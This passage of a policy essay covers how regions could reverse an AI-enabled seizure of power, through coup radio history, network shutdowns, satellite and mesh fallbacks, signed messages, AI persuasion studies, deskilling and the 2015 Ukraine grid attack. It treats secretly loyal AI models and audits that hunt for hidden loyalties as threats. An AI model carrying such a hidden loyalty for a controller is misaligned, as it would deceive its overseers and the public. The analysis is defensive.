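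The plotters could not silence radio stations outside Algeria. On Sunday evening, de Gaulle appeared in his old uniform and forbade every French person, and soldiers above all, to carry out the generals' orders. According to Brazzoduro's *Le transistor pendant la guerre d’Algérie*, Radio Monte-Carlo, which people could receive in Algeria, repeated the speech every hour. Many conscripts had bought portable transistor radios for music and for news of when they could go home, and the batteries lasted up to six months. The generals also used radio to promise the conscripts shorter service, but many refused to follow the rebel officers. Challe surrendered on 26 April.

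France's information minister called this a "victory of transistors", and the phrase stuck. Mitsuishi, in *De Gaulle’s ‘victoire du transistor’ of 1961 against Generals’ Putsch*, borrows a line from the thriller *The Day of the Jackal* to describe de Gaulle's use of radio. Brazzoduro thinks the minister exaggerated but was right that the radios mattered. Clearly the speech reached the conscripts and many of them resisted, but nobody can say how many resisted because of it. An editorial from the time, reposted by La Presse anarchiste (2013), suggests that the speech gave legal cover to an opposition the conscripts already felt. This seems plausible, and it gives the speech less credit than the legend does.

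The plot was also weak. Some senior commanders refused to join. *From Counter-Insurgents to Right Wing Terrorists* (Grau, 2016) attributes the coup's quick end to divisions and hesitation among the plotters. A banker told the Swiss consul general that Algeria would soon run short of fuel, medicine and milk if mainland France blockaded it. The coup might well have failed even without the radios, but probably more slowly and with more fighting.

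### Istanbul and Ankara, July 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army closed the bridges over the Bosphorus and deployed tanks and aircraft in Istanbul and Ankara. Soldiers occupied TRT, the state broadcaster, and soon after midnight forced a newsreader to read their declaration. Minutes later, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared by video call on CNN Türk, a private news channel. The presenter held her phone up to the studio camera while he asked people to go out to the squares and airports.

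The plotters also attacked Türksat, the company whose satellites carried Turkish television, but they failed to take the private channels off the air. Soldiers did not reach CNN Türk's studios until about three in the morning, by which time crowds had surrounded many of the tanks. The coup had largely collapsed by daybreak. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters.

The video call is the best-remembered appeal of that night, but more than an hour earlier the prime minister had phoned another private channel to say that part of the military was acting without authority. Some people were already in the streets by the time of the video call. Mosques called people out over their loudspeakers, and nobody has convincingly separated the effects of these appeals. The plotters also had military problems. They had started hours ahead of schedule because they feared discovery, and the commander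 of the army in Istanbul denounced them on television.

In both the Algiers and Turkish coup attempts, the president was free, nearly everyone recognised him, and ordinary people already owned the devices that carried his appeal. Radio Monte-Carlo was safe because it was far away. Turkey had too many private channels for the plotters to silence in one night.

Neither case shows that such channels would work against a president. Within two weeks of the coup attempt, Erdoğan's government closed more than 100 media outlets. It ruled under a state of emergency for the next two years and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. In 2018, CNN Türk's owner sold it to a business group close to the government, so anyone guarding against a power grab by the head of government could no longer count the channel as an independent holder.

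### The power to cut networks

Governments now cut communications often. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), compiled for the digital rights group Access Now, counts at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Myanmar had 95 of the 2025 shutdowns and India had 65, together just over half. The count includes blocks on single platforms as well as national blackouts, so it doesn't measure how many people lost all access.

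Shutdowns can backfire because everyone notices them at once. When Nepal's government banned 26 social media platforms in September 2025, mass protests followed, and more than 75 people reportedly died. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister soon resigned. In Tamu, a township in Myanmar, residents head for the shelters when they lose phone signal because they have learned that an air strike often follows. The five regions in the earlier example could also treat an outage as a warning by agreeing that key staff will go to a named meeting place if every network fails for three hours, though an ordinary power cut would sometimes bring them there for nothing.

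On 8 January 2026, Iran's government cut off nearly all internet access during mass protests, and people were still offline more than 90 hours later, according to TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026). Rosson and Anthonio call the blackout one of the most comprehensive and longest in the country's history. By 12 February, a human rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings and was examining more than 11,730 other cases.

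Iranians had smuggled in terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. After its war with Israel in June 2025, the government made it a crime to buy, sell or use such equipment, with a possible death sentence for using it against the regime. In January it reportedly targeted Starlink connections as well. Monitors described heavy disruption in some districts, probably from jamming, but other terminals kept working, and people used them to send videos of the crackdown abroad. Satellite service did not replace the network that most Iranians had lost.

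Democracies also have legal powers to cut networks. In the United States, a 1934 law lets the president close or take over radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, and wired networks after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. It defines radio broadly enough to include mobile phones. No president has used it to shut down the internet, so it is unclear how far a court would let one go. India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 lets the national or a state government suspend services, or temporarily take over a network, in a public emergency or for public safety. Under the current rules, a suspension can last up to 15 days. A committee must review it within five days, but the committee's members are senior officials of the government that ordered the suspension. In Britain, a minister can direct the communications regulator to suspend a provider's service for national security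 or public safety.

Under these laws, a head of government may be able to order the first blackout legally, before the carriers have any clear reason to refuse. Outside criticism usually comes too late to stop it. Election observers condemned Tanzania's five-day blackout during its October 2025 elections. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* describes this as the first time they had publicly condemned the practice.

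### Satellite internet under one owner

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna about the size of a pizza box. It sends data to a satellite roughly 550 kilometres up, which passes it to a ground station, sometimes through other satellites. Since that ground station can be in another country, a government can't cut the connection by giving orders to its own carriers. It has to jam the signal, find the terminals, frighten their users or persuade the company to stop serving them.

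Governments and armed groups are learning to shut down satellite internet. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 such shutdowns in seven countries in 2025, up from four shutdowns in 2024. In Myanmar, armed groups closed cafés that offered Starlink, arrested owners of terminals and confiscated equipment. In Chad, a sudden demand by the authorities for permit fees was enough to cut off two refugee camps for three days, because Starlink was their only internet service.

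SpaceX can also disconnect users itself. When Thailand cut electricity and internet service to scam centres across the border in Myanmar, the centres switched to generators and Starlink. In October 2025, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. The decision was easy to defend, but whoever controls the company could disconnect parliaments and newspapers in the same way. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a 2022 counter-offensive. SpaceX disputed the report.

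SpaceX, which runs Starlink, also develops frontier AI, so the leader of an AI company, Elon Musk, already controls the most widely used way around a government blackout. The US government also has legal authority over SpaceX. Starlink is independent of the government an Iranian protester fears most, but it isn't independent for an American governor worried about Washington or Musk. Even without bad intentions, having one owner means that a single fault can disable the whole network. In July 2025, a fault in SpaceX's own software took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours.

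An office that depends on satellites should therefore have terminals from two companies under different governments. Eutelsat, a French company, is one option, though its network is smaller and its equipment usually costs more. The office should also test both terminals every month, because a company can lock an unpaid or unregistered terminal without anyone noticing until an emergency.

### Fallbacks without the internet

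No fallback does every job, so a region needs several that fail for different reasons.

| Channel | Reach | What could stop it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several carriers and cables | Whole country, at full speed | An order to all carriers, a shared cable, loss of power | Ordinary work for as long as possible |
| Satellite terminals | Almost anywhere with a clear view of the sky | The owner, jamming, confiscation | Linking offices, sending video abroad |
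| Shortwave broadcasts | Thousands of kilometres, in one direction | Jamming, lack of a transmitter | Public appeals |
| Amateur radio | From one town to the whole world | Arrests, direction-finding equipment | Reports between towns |
| Phone mesh | Usually tens of metres per hop | Too few users, flat batteries | Crowds and large buildings |
| Small radio mesh | Often several kilometres per hop | Jamming, too many messages | Short instructions |

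Having several carriers helps only if they don't share a weakness. Two companies may rent fibres in the same cable, or buy their international connection from the same wholesaler. In October 2025, a disruption at the landing station of an undersea cable in Cameroon also cut service in the Central African Republic, whose traffic passes through Cameroon. Many mobile phone masts have only a few hours of battery power, so in a power cut they may stop working before the phones they serve.

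A *shortwave radio* transmitter abroad can reach a whole country because the upper atmosphere bends its signal back to the ground, and, as in Algiers, listening leaves no record in any network. But foreign broadcasters have closed many of their shortwave transmitters since the Cold War, and few young people own a receiver. *Amateur radio* operators use some of the same frequencies to talk or to send text slowly. Most countries forbid them to encrypt messages, so amateur radio suits public reports better than secret plans. The police can also find a station by measuring the direction of its signal from several places.

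In a *mesh network*, each device passes on messages for the others, so the network needs no central mast. Phones can do this over Bluetooth with an app that people install beforehand, but messages will travel only where many people have it. Small dedicated radios cost roughly $40 each and reach much further, but they are very slow. On a typical setting, all the radios in an area share one channel of about 1 kilobit per second.

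At that speed the channel carries 3.6 million bits an hour, or 450,000 bytes. If each message is 200 bytes, about two short sentences, the channel can carry at most 2,250 messages an hour, before overhead. If three other radios have to repeat each message on the same channel, the limit falls to about 560. If address data and collisions also take up half of the capacity, it falls to about 280.

Sending a separate message to each of the 50,000 essential staff in the earlier example would take 22 hours at the ideal rate and more than a week at 280 messages an hour. Sending a single message to everyone would take 1.6 seconds, or about 13 seconds with the repeats and waste. Operators should therefore use the channel for a few announcements to everyone and brief reports from chosen people, not for private conversations.

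The equipment is cheap. Putting satellite terminals in 200 offices would cost the regions $100,000 at the start, at $500 each, and $240,000 a year in subscriptions, at $100 a month each. A thousand small radios would add $40,000. Training people to use them would probably cost more.

### Proving who is speaking

In 1920, German strikers trusted a strike call on which someone else had written the ministers' names, and in 2016, Turks trusted a video call from President Erdoğan shown on a phone screen. AI can now imitate a voice from a short recording and produce convincing video, so neither would be good evidence today that a message was authentic.

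A forger can succeed just by making officials unsure which messages are real. Suppose a country's president escapes the capital and calls on officials to disobey the controller. The controller could release ten fake videos in which the same president tells officials to stay home, surrenders or calls for violence. Officials who can't tell which video is real will probably wait, which helps whoever holds the ministries. The controller can also dismiss the genuine appeal as a fake.

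A *digital signature* makes forgery much harder. The sender's software calculates it from the exact text of the message and a secret number called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without an internet connection, and changing even one letter of the message makes the check fail. Each message should include a date and a serial number so that nobody can reuse an old one. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, about a third of a 200-byte radio message. Signatures that should resist quantum computers are much longer. The smallest version of the American standard ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, so one signature would need 13 of these messages.

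People need the public keys before the crisis, from several sources that a controller can't quietly replace. A government could print them on ballot papers and tax letters, and libraries and newspapers could keep copies. Phone makers could build signature checks into their emergency alerts, though they could also break those checks with an update.

A valid signature shows which key someone used, but not whether the signer was free or had legal authority. A lawful president's signature on an illegal decree would still be genuine. It is therefore better to give separate keys to the president, the speaker of parliament, the chief justice, the leader of the opposition and a representative of the regions, and to show the public who has signed. Requiring more signatures makes it harder for the controller to forge a message but easier to block a genuine appeal. If a message needs three of the five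 signatures, the controller has to capture three keys to forge or block it.

*Agreed codes* work for small groups. A hospital director and a regional governor can exchange a sealed list of words in person and use each word once. They can also agree on a harmless-sounding phrase that means "someone is forcing me to say this". A list fails if either person betrays it, so each pair should have its own.

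*Known people* spread messages more slowly but are much harder to fake. A nurse may not trust a video of the president, but she can ask a union representative she has worked with for ten years. Chains of personal contacts have to be short because messages get lost at each step. If each person passes a message to five others, it can reach 50,000 staff in seven rounds. But if one in five people fails to pass it on or can't be found, each person in the last round has only a 21% chance of getting it. A radio announcement that local representatives then confirm in person avoids most of this loss.

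A town could test this by sending its staff one genuine and one forged message while their phones and internet are off. It should then count how many staff got the genuine message within two hours and how many acted on the forgery.

These methods help most when there is a clear event to announce, and a takeover through secretly loyal AI may not involve one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought worries that powerful people will deliberately create confusion, or that events will move too fast for the public to follow. Signatures can't solve this, because the officials who hold the keys may not know what is happening either. Longview Philanthropy suggests AI tools that would give every journalist, judge and legislative aide the equivalent of an expert research team, but expects the market to supply too few such tools. The tools would also have to run on models the controller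 can't alter.

### What a persuasive AI could do for a controller

Someone who owns the channels might try to persuade people instead of silencing them. Two experiments from 2026 seem at first to disagree about how well this would work.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked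 to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were bad at noticing false ones. But among people the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

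*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot service, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot subtly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden campaign moved support by an estimated 1 percentage point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, though it had a small effect on a broader measure of attitudes. The open conversation moved support by 21 points.

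The results are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues measured what happens once someone agrees to a long political discussion, while Velez and colleagues found that such discussions rarely arise by themselves. In their hidden campaign, the topic never came up for 40% of users. If only 5% of a country's people had the open conversation and reacted as the participants did, national support would move by about 1 point.

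This is fairly reassuring about an AI company that secretly adjusts its chatbot, but less so about a controller who owns all the channels. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the hidden campaign had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story and conversation suggestions to the service, and the share nearly doubled within three weeks. A controller could make such changes on every platform, require people to use a government chatbot to get benefits, and remove the opposing arguments that the participants could still find elsewhere.

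Neither experiment measured whether people believe that others are resisting, which matters most in the first days of a seizure. A controller may only need to convince each of the bank clerks that the other 99 have given in, not convert them to a new ideology. This is easier when the controller decides what the clerks can see. One independent channel that shows the true number of refusals could undo much of that persuasion.

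### Criminals and plotters on the same networks

Networks that a controller can't shut down are also useful to people a lawful government has good reason to stop, such as those running scam centres in Myanmar. Plotters also need to communicate, and in 2016 a group of Turkish officers coordinated part of their coup attempt through WhatsApp. Open channels can also get people killed during fighting. Some resistance forces in Myanmar shut down satellite internet in their own areas because they feared leaks about the junta's air strikes.

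A general communications shutdown meant to cut off coup plotters usually hurts the lawful side more, because the plotters can still give orders over military radios, which the public doesn't have. On the night of the Turkish coup attempt, monitors reported that access to several social media sites was restricted for over an hour. If the restriction had covered video calls, it could have kept the president from addressing the country. Orders against particular accounts or terminals do less damage, and the police can still search a suspect's phone or get a warrant to track a particular radio.

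Legislatures could limit the power to shut down networks without abolishing it. A minister might be allowed to cut service in one district for six hours, for example to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone. A wider or longer shutdown would need the approval of a judge and the speaker of parliament, each signing with a separate key, and the law would protect carriers that refused an order without both signatures. The rule would sometimes delay a justified shutdown, but it would give an engineer ordered to disconnect the country a simple way to tell whether the order is legal.

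## People who can run essential systems without the controller's AI

The people who run networks, power stations, hospitals and tax offices can help reverse a power grab in two ways. They can keep a service going after the controller switches off its AI, or after nobody trusts that AI any more, and they can refuse to run the service for the controller. Their refusal matters only if the service still needs them, for example if disconnecting a country from the network still requires an engineer.

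Making a system easy to run without the controller's AI conflicts with keeping it vulnerable to a strike. If three people can run a water company, the controller's opponents can easily keep it going, but so can the controller during a strike.

### What automation does to a strike

Suppose a region's electricity grid has 40 qualified operators and needs 12 to run round the clock. A strike works only if at least 29 operators refuse to work, leaving fewer than 12. If each operator independently has a 20% chance of working for the controller, the controller has a 9% chance of getting at least 12. If AI then takes over most of the work and three operators are enough, a strike works only if at least 38 refuse. The controller's chance of getting enough operators rises to 99%, even though each operator is as likely to refuse as before.

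The company probably wouldn't keep 40 people for a job that takes three. If it cuts the staff to ten, the controller has fewer people to ask, and the chance falls to 32%. But ten people are much easier to bribe, threaten or pick for their loyalty, so the assumed 20% would be too low.

Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage as employers gain AI alternatives. They also describe an earlier step, "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a job, firms spend less on training for it and fewer newcomers learn it, even before AI can do the work. A country could therefore lose its skilled staff before it can replace them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, or if robots lag well behind software, manual workers will keep their leverage longer.

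Office workers are more exposed to automation, though large offices change slowly. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) reports that Pentagon staff officers still do essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956. Canter, who has done the job, wants to automate much of it but warns that going too far would weaken the staff's critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability. Bureaucratic inertia is the main reason a Pentagon order still passes through many people who could question it.

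The strike of 1920 shut off Berlin's gas and electricity within days. An automated grid would keep running during a strike until something broke that only a person could fix. If that took 30 days, the strikers would need a month's wages and would have to stay out of prison that long before they put much pressure on the controller. A strike could still help reverse the power grab, but it would work slowly and depend on payment reserves and communications that others had kept.

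Much of the remaining leverage would belong to people who maintain the automation, such as the technicians who replace failed chips and cooling pumps in data centres. A strike by a few hundred of them might halt more than a strike by thousands of clerks, but a controller can also afford to pay a few hundred people well and watch them closely. Even a strike that stops nothing can show soldiers and officials how many people refuse to cooperate, if the strikers can get the news out.

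### Ukraine, 23 December 2015

The best evidence that people can take over from a hostile control system comes from Ukraine. Intruders there began cutting off substations belonging to Kyivoblenergo, a regional electricity distributor, and hit two more distributors within half an hour. About 225,000 customers lost power. These were the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by the cybersecurity training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services, but the report does not attribute the attacks to anyone.

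The attackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They had emailed infected Word and Excel files to office staff, stolen passwords and used them to reach the network that controls the grid. On the day of the attack, they took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and used the normal control software to open circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. They disconnected at least 30 substations, the number Kyivoblenergo alone reported, so the usual count of 27 is too low.

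The attackers had also prepared to slow the repairs. They erased workstations and servers, and they corrupted the devices that pass commands from the control room to the substations, so the operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even with new workstations. In at least one company, they reprogrammed the backup power supply so that its own buildings would lose electricity too. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, which kept customers from reporting the outage.

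Field crews restored power by going to the substations, switching the equipment to manual and closing the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo had reconnected all its customers by 6:56 that evening. According to SANS, the three companies restored all service within three to six hours, and local staff said they were running the grid without its control software, which was still infected. Two months later, the companies were still working under constraints.

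SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation than the Ukrainian companies did may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. An intruder could remotely black out dozens of the Ukrainian companies' substations, but the companies had breakers with a manual mode and crews who knew how to use it. Recovery time also depends on the number of crews. If a crew needs an hour for each substation, including travel, ten crews can restore 30 substations in three hours, while five crews would need 60 hours to restore 300.

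The attack was also fairly mild. SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on Ukraine's power system as low, since it affected a small share of customers for a few hours, and the breakers still worked. A controller inside the country could do more than foreign hackers, such as arrest the crews or order them to stay home. The crews would have to cut the remote connection before closing any breakers, or the controller could open them again. SANS and E-ISAC advise utilities to rehearse cutting remote access, store clean copies of their control software and be able to run the grid as separate islands.

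A grid can keep supplying power after its control software stops, because electricity flows until something opens a breaker or a line fails. The SANS analyst had seen many control systems fail without causing an outage. A region that stops trusting the controller's AI could therefore disconnect it and keep the power on for a while, at greater risk, as long as people could deal with the next fault.

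### How fast skills fade

A manual switch is of little use if nobody remembers when it is safe to close it. The most widely discussed evidence that AI can erode skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

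The drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The study was not randomised, and patients in the later months may have differed from those in the earlier ones. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Their apparent gain from start to finish disappeared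 once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The margin of error in the Norwegian trial allows a drop to about 23% among the experienced doctors, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A moderate loss in some clinics and none in others would fit both results. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, though it covered only six doctors. The doctors in all these studies kept doing colonoscopies, which put them in a much better position to retain their skills than someone who has watched a machine run a power station for five years.

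There is somewhat stronger evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly split 52 software developers, most of them junior, into two groups. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that used an unfamiliar programming library, but only one had an AI assistant, which could write the whole solution on request. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

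Anthropic reports in its summary of the trial that the gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). That is the skill people need most when they have to take over a failing system. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter a great deal. Four developers who let it do everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But the developers chose these approaches themselves, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The trial was also small, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a year later.

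Other research supports this, though not conclusively. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to the rosters of elite contests. The paper suggests this is because qualifying for such contests takes real skill, which screens out people who let AI do their practice for them. If so, an exam without AI is a good way to find out who can still do a job.

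Employers may not notice if newcomers are failing to acquire skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI at work mostly show how people use skills they already have, and are of little use for judging whether newcomers are acquiring them. It does not claim proof that AI erodes learning on a large scale.

Skills also fade from lack of use, even without AI. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. These are averages, and the rates may vary with the type and complexity of the task. Earlier research suggests that mental skills fade faster than physical ones, so a grid operator may forget how to diagnose a fault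 sooner than how to close a breaker.

### Fogbank

An organisation can lose a skill even if it has plenty of money and strong reasons to keep it. Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, then stopped production and dismantled the plant except for a small pilot facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type, the W76, which required more Fogbank.

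The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in March 2009 that NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make it. NNSA had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". NNSA had recognised the danger in 2000 and planned to build a new plant early, experiment in the pilot facility and develop a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, and for a time NNSA moved the pilot facility's money elsewhere. NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008.

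In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied losing the recipe and said that any complex new production line has such problems, but it agreed that losing experienced staff had made the work harder. It had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, so the skill was recoverable. But recovering it took years in a rich country at peace, and a region trying to relearn how to run its water supply after a seizure of power might have only days.

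### Keeping enough qualified people

A government can avoid this by deciding in advance which skills to keep and how many people need them. It should start by listing the *essential functions*, based on how soon people would suffer if each one stopped. A city can't do without water, electricity or emergency medicine for more than a few days, but it can usually wait a month for building permits. The list should be short, because every function on it costs money.

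Each function then needs a *minimum staff*, the number of people who could run it through a bad week without the controller's AI. In the grid example, that number is 12. If the company hires nobody and 10% of its remaining operators leave each year, its staff falls from 40 to 12 in about eleven years. If 25% leave each year, this takes about four years.

Even these estimates are too optimistic. Some operators would be ill, under arrest or too frightened to come, so if a third might be missing, the company needs 18 on its list to get 12. Operators may also lose their skills before they leave. The table shows what happens if, each year, 15% of those who stay fail a test and never requalify.

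| Assumption | Time until too few operators remain, if 10% leave each year | If 25% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 needed, skills kept up | 11.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 18 needed, skills kept up | 7.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 12 needed, 15% of the rest lose their skills each year | 4.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 18 needed, 15% of the rest lose their skills each year | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |

If nobody practises at all, the minimum could be out of reach within a year, even with all 40 still on the payroll.

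Training time makes the problem more urgent. If a new operator takes three years to qualify, a company in the bottom row that starts recruiting today is already too late. Once the company is down to 18 operators, replacing the 10% who leave each year takes about two newly qualified people. That is much easier than rebuilding the profession, but someone experienced has to teach them.

Operators must keep *manual modes* when they buy new equipment. A utility can insist on breakers, pumps and valves that staff can work by hand at the site. It also needs paper diagrams, passwords that work without a central login and tools that do not depend on the vendor. Some of this applies to offices too. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls for an "analogue fallback" in military command and for training that makes officers question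 an AI's advice. Similarly, a court could keep a paper register of urgent cases and have judges decide a few each month without AI.

*Practice* must be frequent enough that staff don't lose too much skill between sessions. If accuracy fades steadily at the average rate in the meta-analysis, people lose 30% of the accuracy they gained from training after about four months. An employer who can tolerate that loss should schedule practice every three months. Two days each quarter would use less than 4% of a working year. Staff should practise without AI and spend much of the time finding faults, because AI help seems to harm that skill most.

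*AI auditors* need the same treatment, because a legislature that suspects a model has a secret loyalty needs people who can examine it. If they all work for AI companies, the head of one company could dismiss some of them, and a president could pressure their few employers. The companies can also outbid public bodies for staff, so the 25% column in the table is probably more realistic for auditors than the 10% column. A country should have at least two teams outside the companies, with different funders and different bosses, perhaps one serving the legislature and one at a university. They could practise on open-weight models, with one team hiding a loyalty in a model and the other trying to find it. The share of hidden loyalties they find would also help the legislature judge how much to trust an audit that finds none.

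### The cost of keeping people, and the case for independent AI

Keeping some human operators as insurance for the electricity supply is reasonable, even if AI does the work better. If an operator costs $100,000 a year and AI could cut the staff from 40 to three, automation would save $3.7 million a year. Keeping 18 operators would give up $1.5 million of that, or $1.50 per person a year in a region of a million people. Keeping the same share of staff in every government office would be very expensive, and most offices don't need it.

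Having doctors practise without AI can harm patients as well as cost money. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 7.6 percentage points more of their patients when they had AI. If a hospital made them do 100 colonoscopies a year without it, they might miss polyps in about eight more patients. Those patients would bear the risk of preserving a skill the hospital might never need. The hospital can avoid most of this harm by having trainees practise on recorded examinations, or by giving the unaided cases to experienced doctors, for whom AI made no measurable difference. With X-rays, a doctor can write down a diagnosis before the AI checks it, so the patient still benefits from the AI.

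A stronger objection is that independent AI could do the work instead. A region that owns its chips and a downloaded model doesn't need the controller's AI, and it may not need hundreds of clerks in reserve either. A stored model can't be lost to retirement, fading skills or threats of arrest, and it can serve thousands of people at once. Independent AI is probably the better option for payroll, benefit claims, translation and legal searches, because the amount of work is large, mistakes are usually reversible, and a few people can check a sample by hand.

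Independent AI is a poor substitute for skilled people where the work is physical or where one hidden fault could be disastrous. It can tell a crew which breaker to close, but if the remote link is down, someone still has to go and close it by hand. People also have to install the AI, repair its machines and judge whether it is trustworthy, so a region that has it needs fewer experts but still needs some.

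Workers can't block an order by refusing it if the controller can replace them with an AI model. If the purpose of keeping people is to let them say no, the law has to require their participation even when a machine could do the job. This would be wasteful for benefit payments, but it makes sense for a small number of coercive acts such as arrests, account freezes and orders to disconnect a network.

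| Function | Better answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water | People with manual controls, AI as adviser | Faults need someone on site, and failure can kill within days |
| Emergency medicine | People who practise without AI, with AI checking where possible | Treatment needs hands, but AI can prevent mistakes |
| Payroll and benefits | Independent AI with a small checking staff | There is too much work for a small human reserve |
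| Searching for hidden loyalties in AI | Human auditors with AI tools from another developer | One compromised model could approve another |
| Arrests, account freezes, network shutdowns | People whose consent the law requires | Their ability to refuse is the safeguard |

Legal protection for refusal also carries risks. Workers could use it to block a lawful shutdown as well as an unlawful one, and a union could use its control of the water supply to demand higher pay. The law can limit these risks by protecting only refusals of specific unlawful orders and by requiring strikers to maintain a minimum service for hospitals and waterworks, as the unions did in 1920. A controller would try to expand that minimum to cover everything, so the law should fix the list of protected services in advance.

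## Setting priorities, spotting erosion and running drills

Each asset depends on the others. Striking power operators need wages, wages need a payment route, and the payment route needs electricity and a way for staff to prove who they are. Planners who protect one asset at a time can easily miss a weakness that all six share.

On 26 September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, stopped 647 state systems. *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025) lists the postal service, emergency calls and public warnings among them. The fire directly destroyed 96 systems, and operators shut down the other 551 to protect them from heat, according to BEST Magazine. Staff at a government office in Seoul could not get in with their mobile entry passes, according to a notice photographed for Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon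 Headquarters*. The disease control agency switched to a telephone hotline and, within a day, to web forms from commercial cloud companies. Relying on those companies worked well after a fire, but it would fail against someone who ran them.

A failure in either electricity or communications can also disrupt the other. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, more than a third of Portuguese mobile users had no service at the worst point. Kehoe's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (2025) found that the peak loss ranged from about 16% of users on one network to over 90% on another, largely because of differences in backup power. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, communication problems between grid companies and large users then made it harder to restore the electricity, and some generators meant to start without outside power failed to do so.

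### One country, three routes to reversal

A hypothetical democracy of 20 million people has five elected regional governments. One domestic AI company hosts most of the state's software and runs the login system for public bodies and unions.

| Asset | Cloud provider | Login system | Electricity | Staff | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
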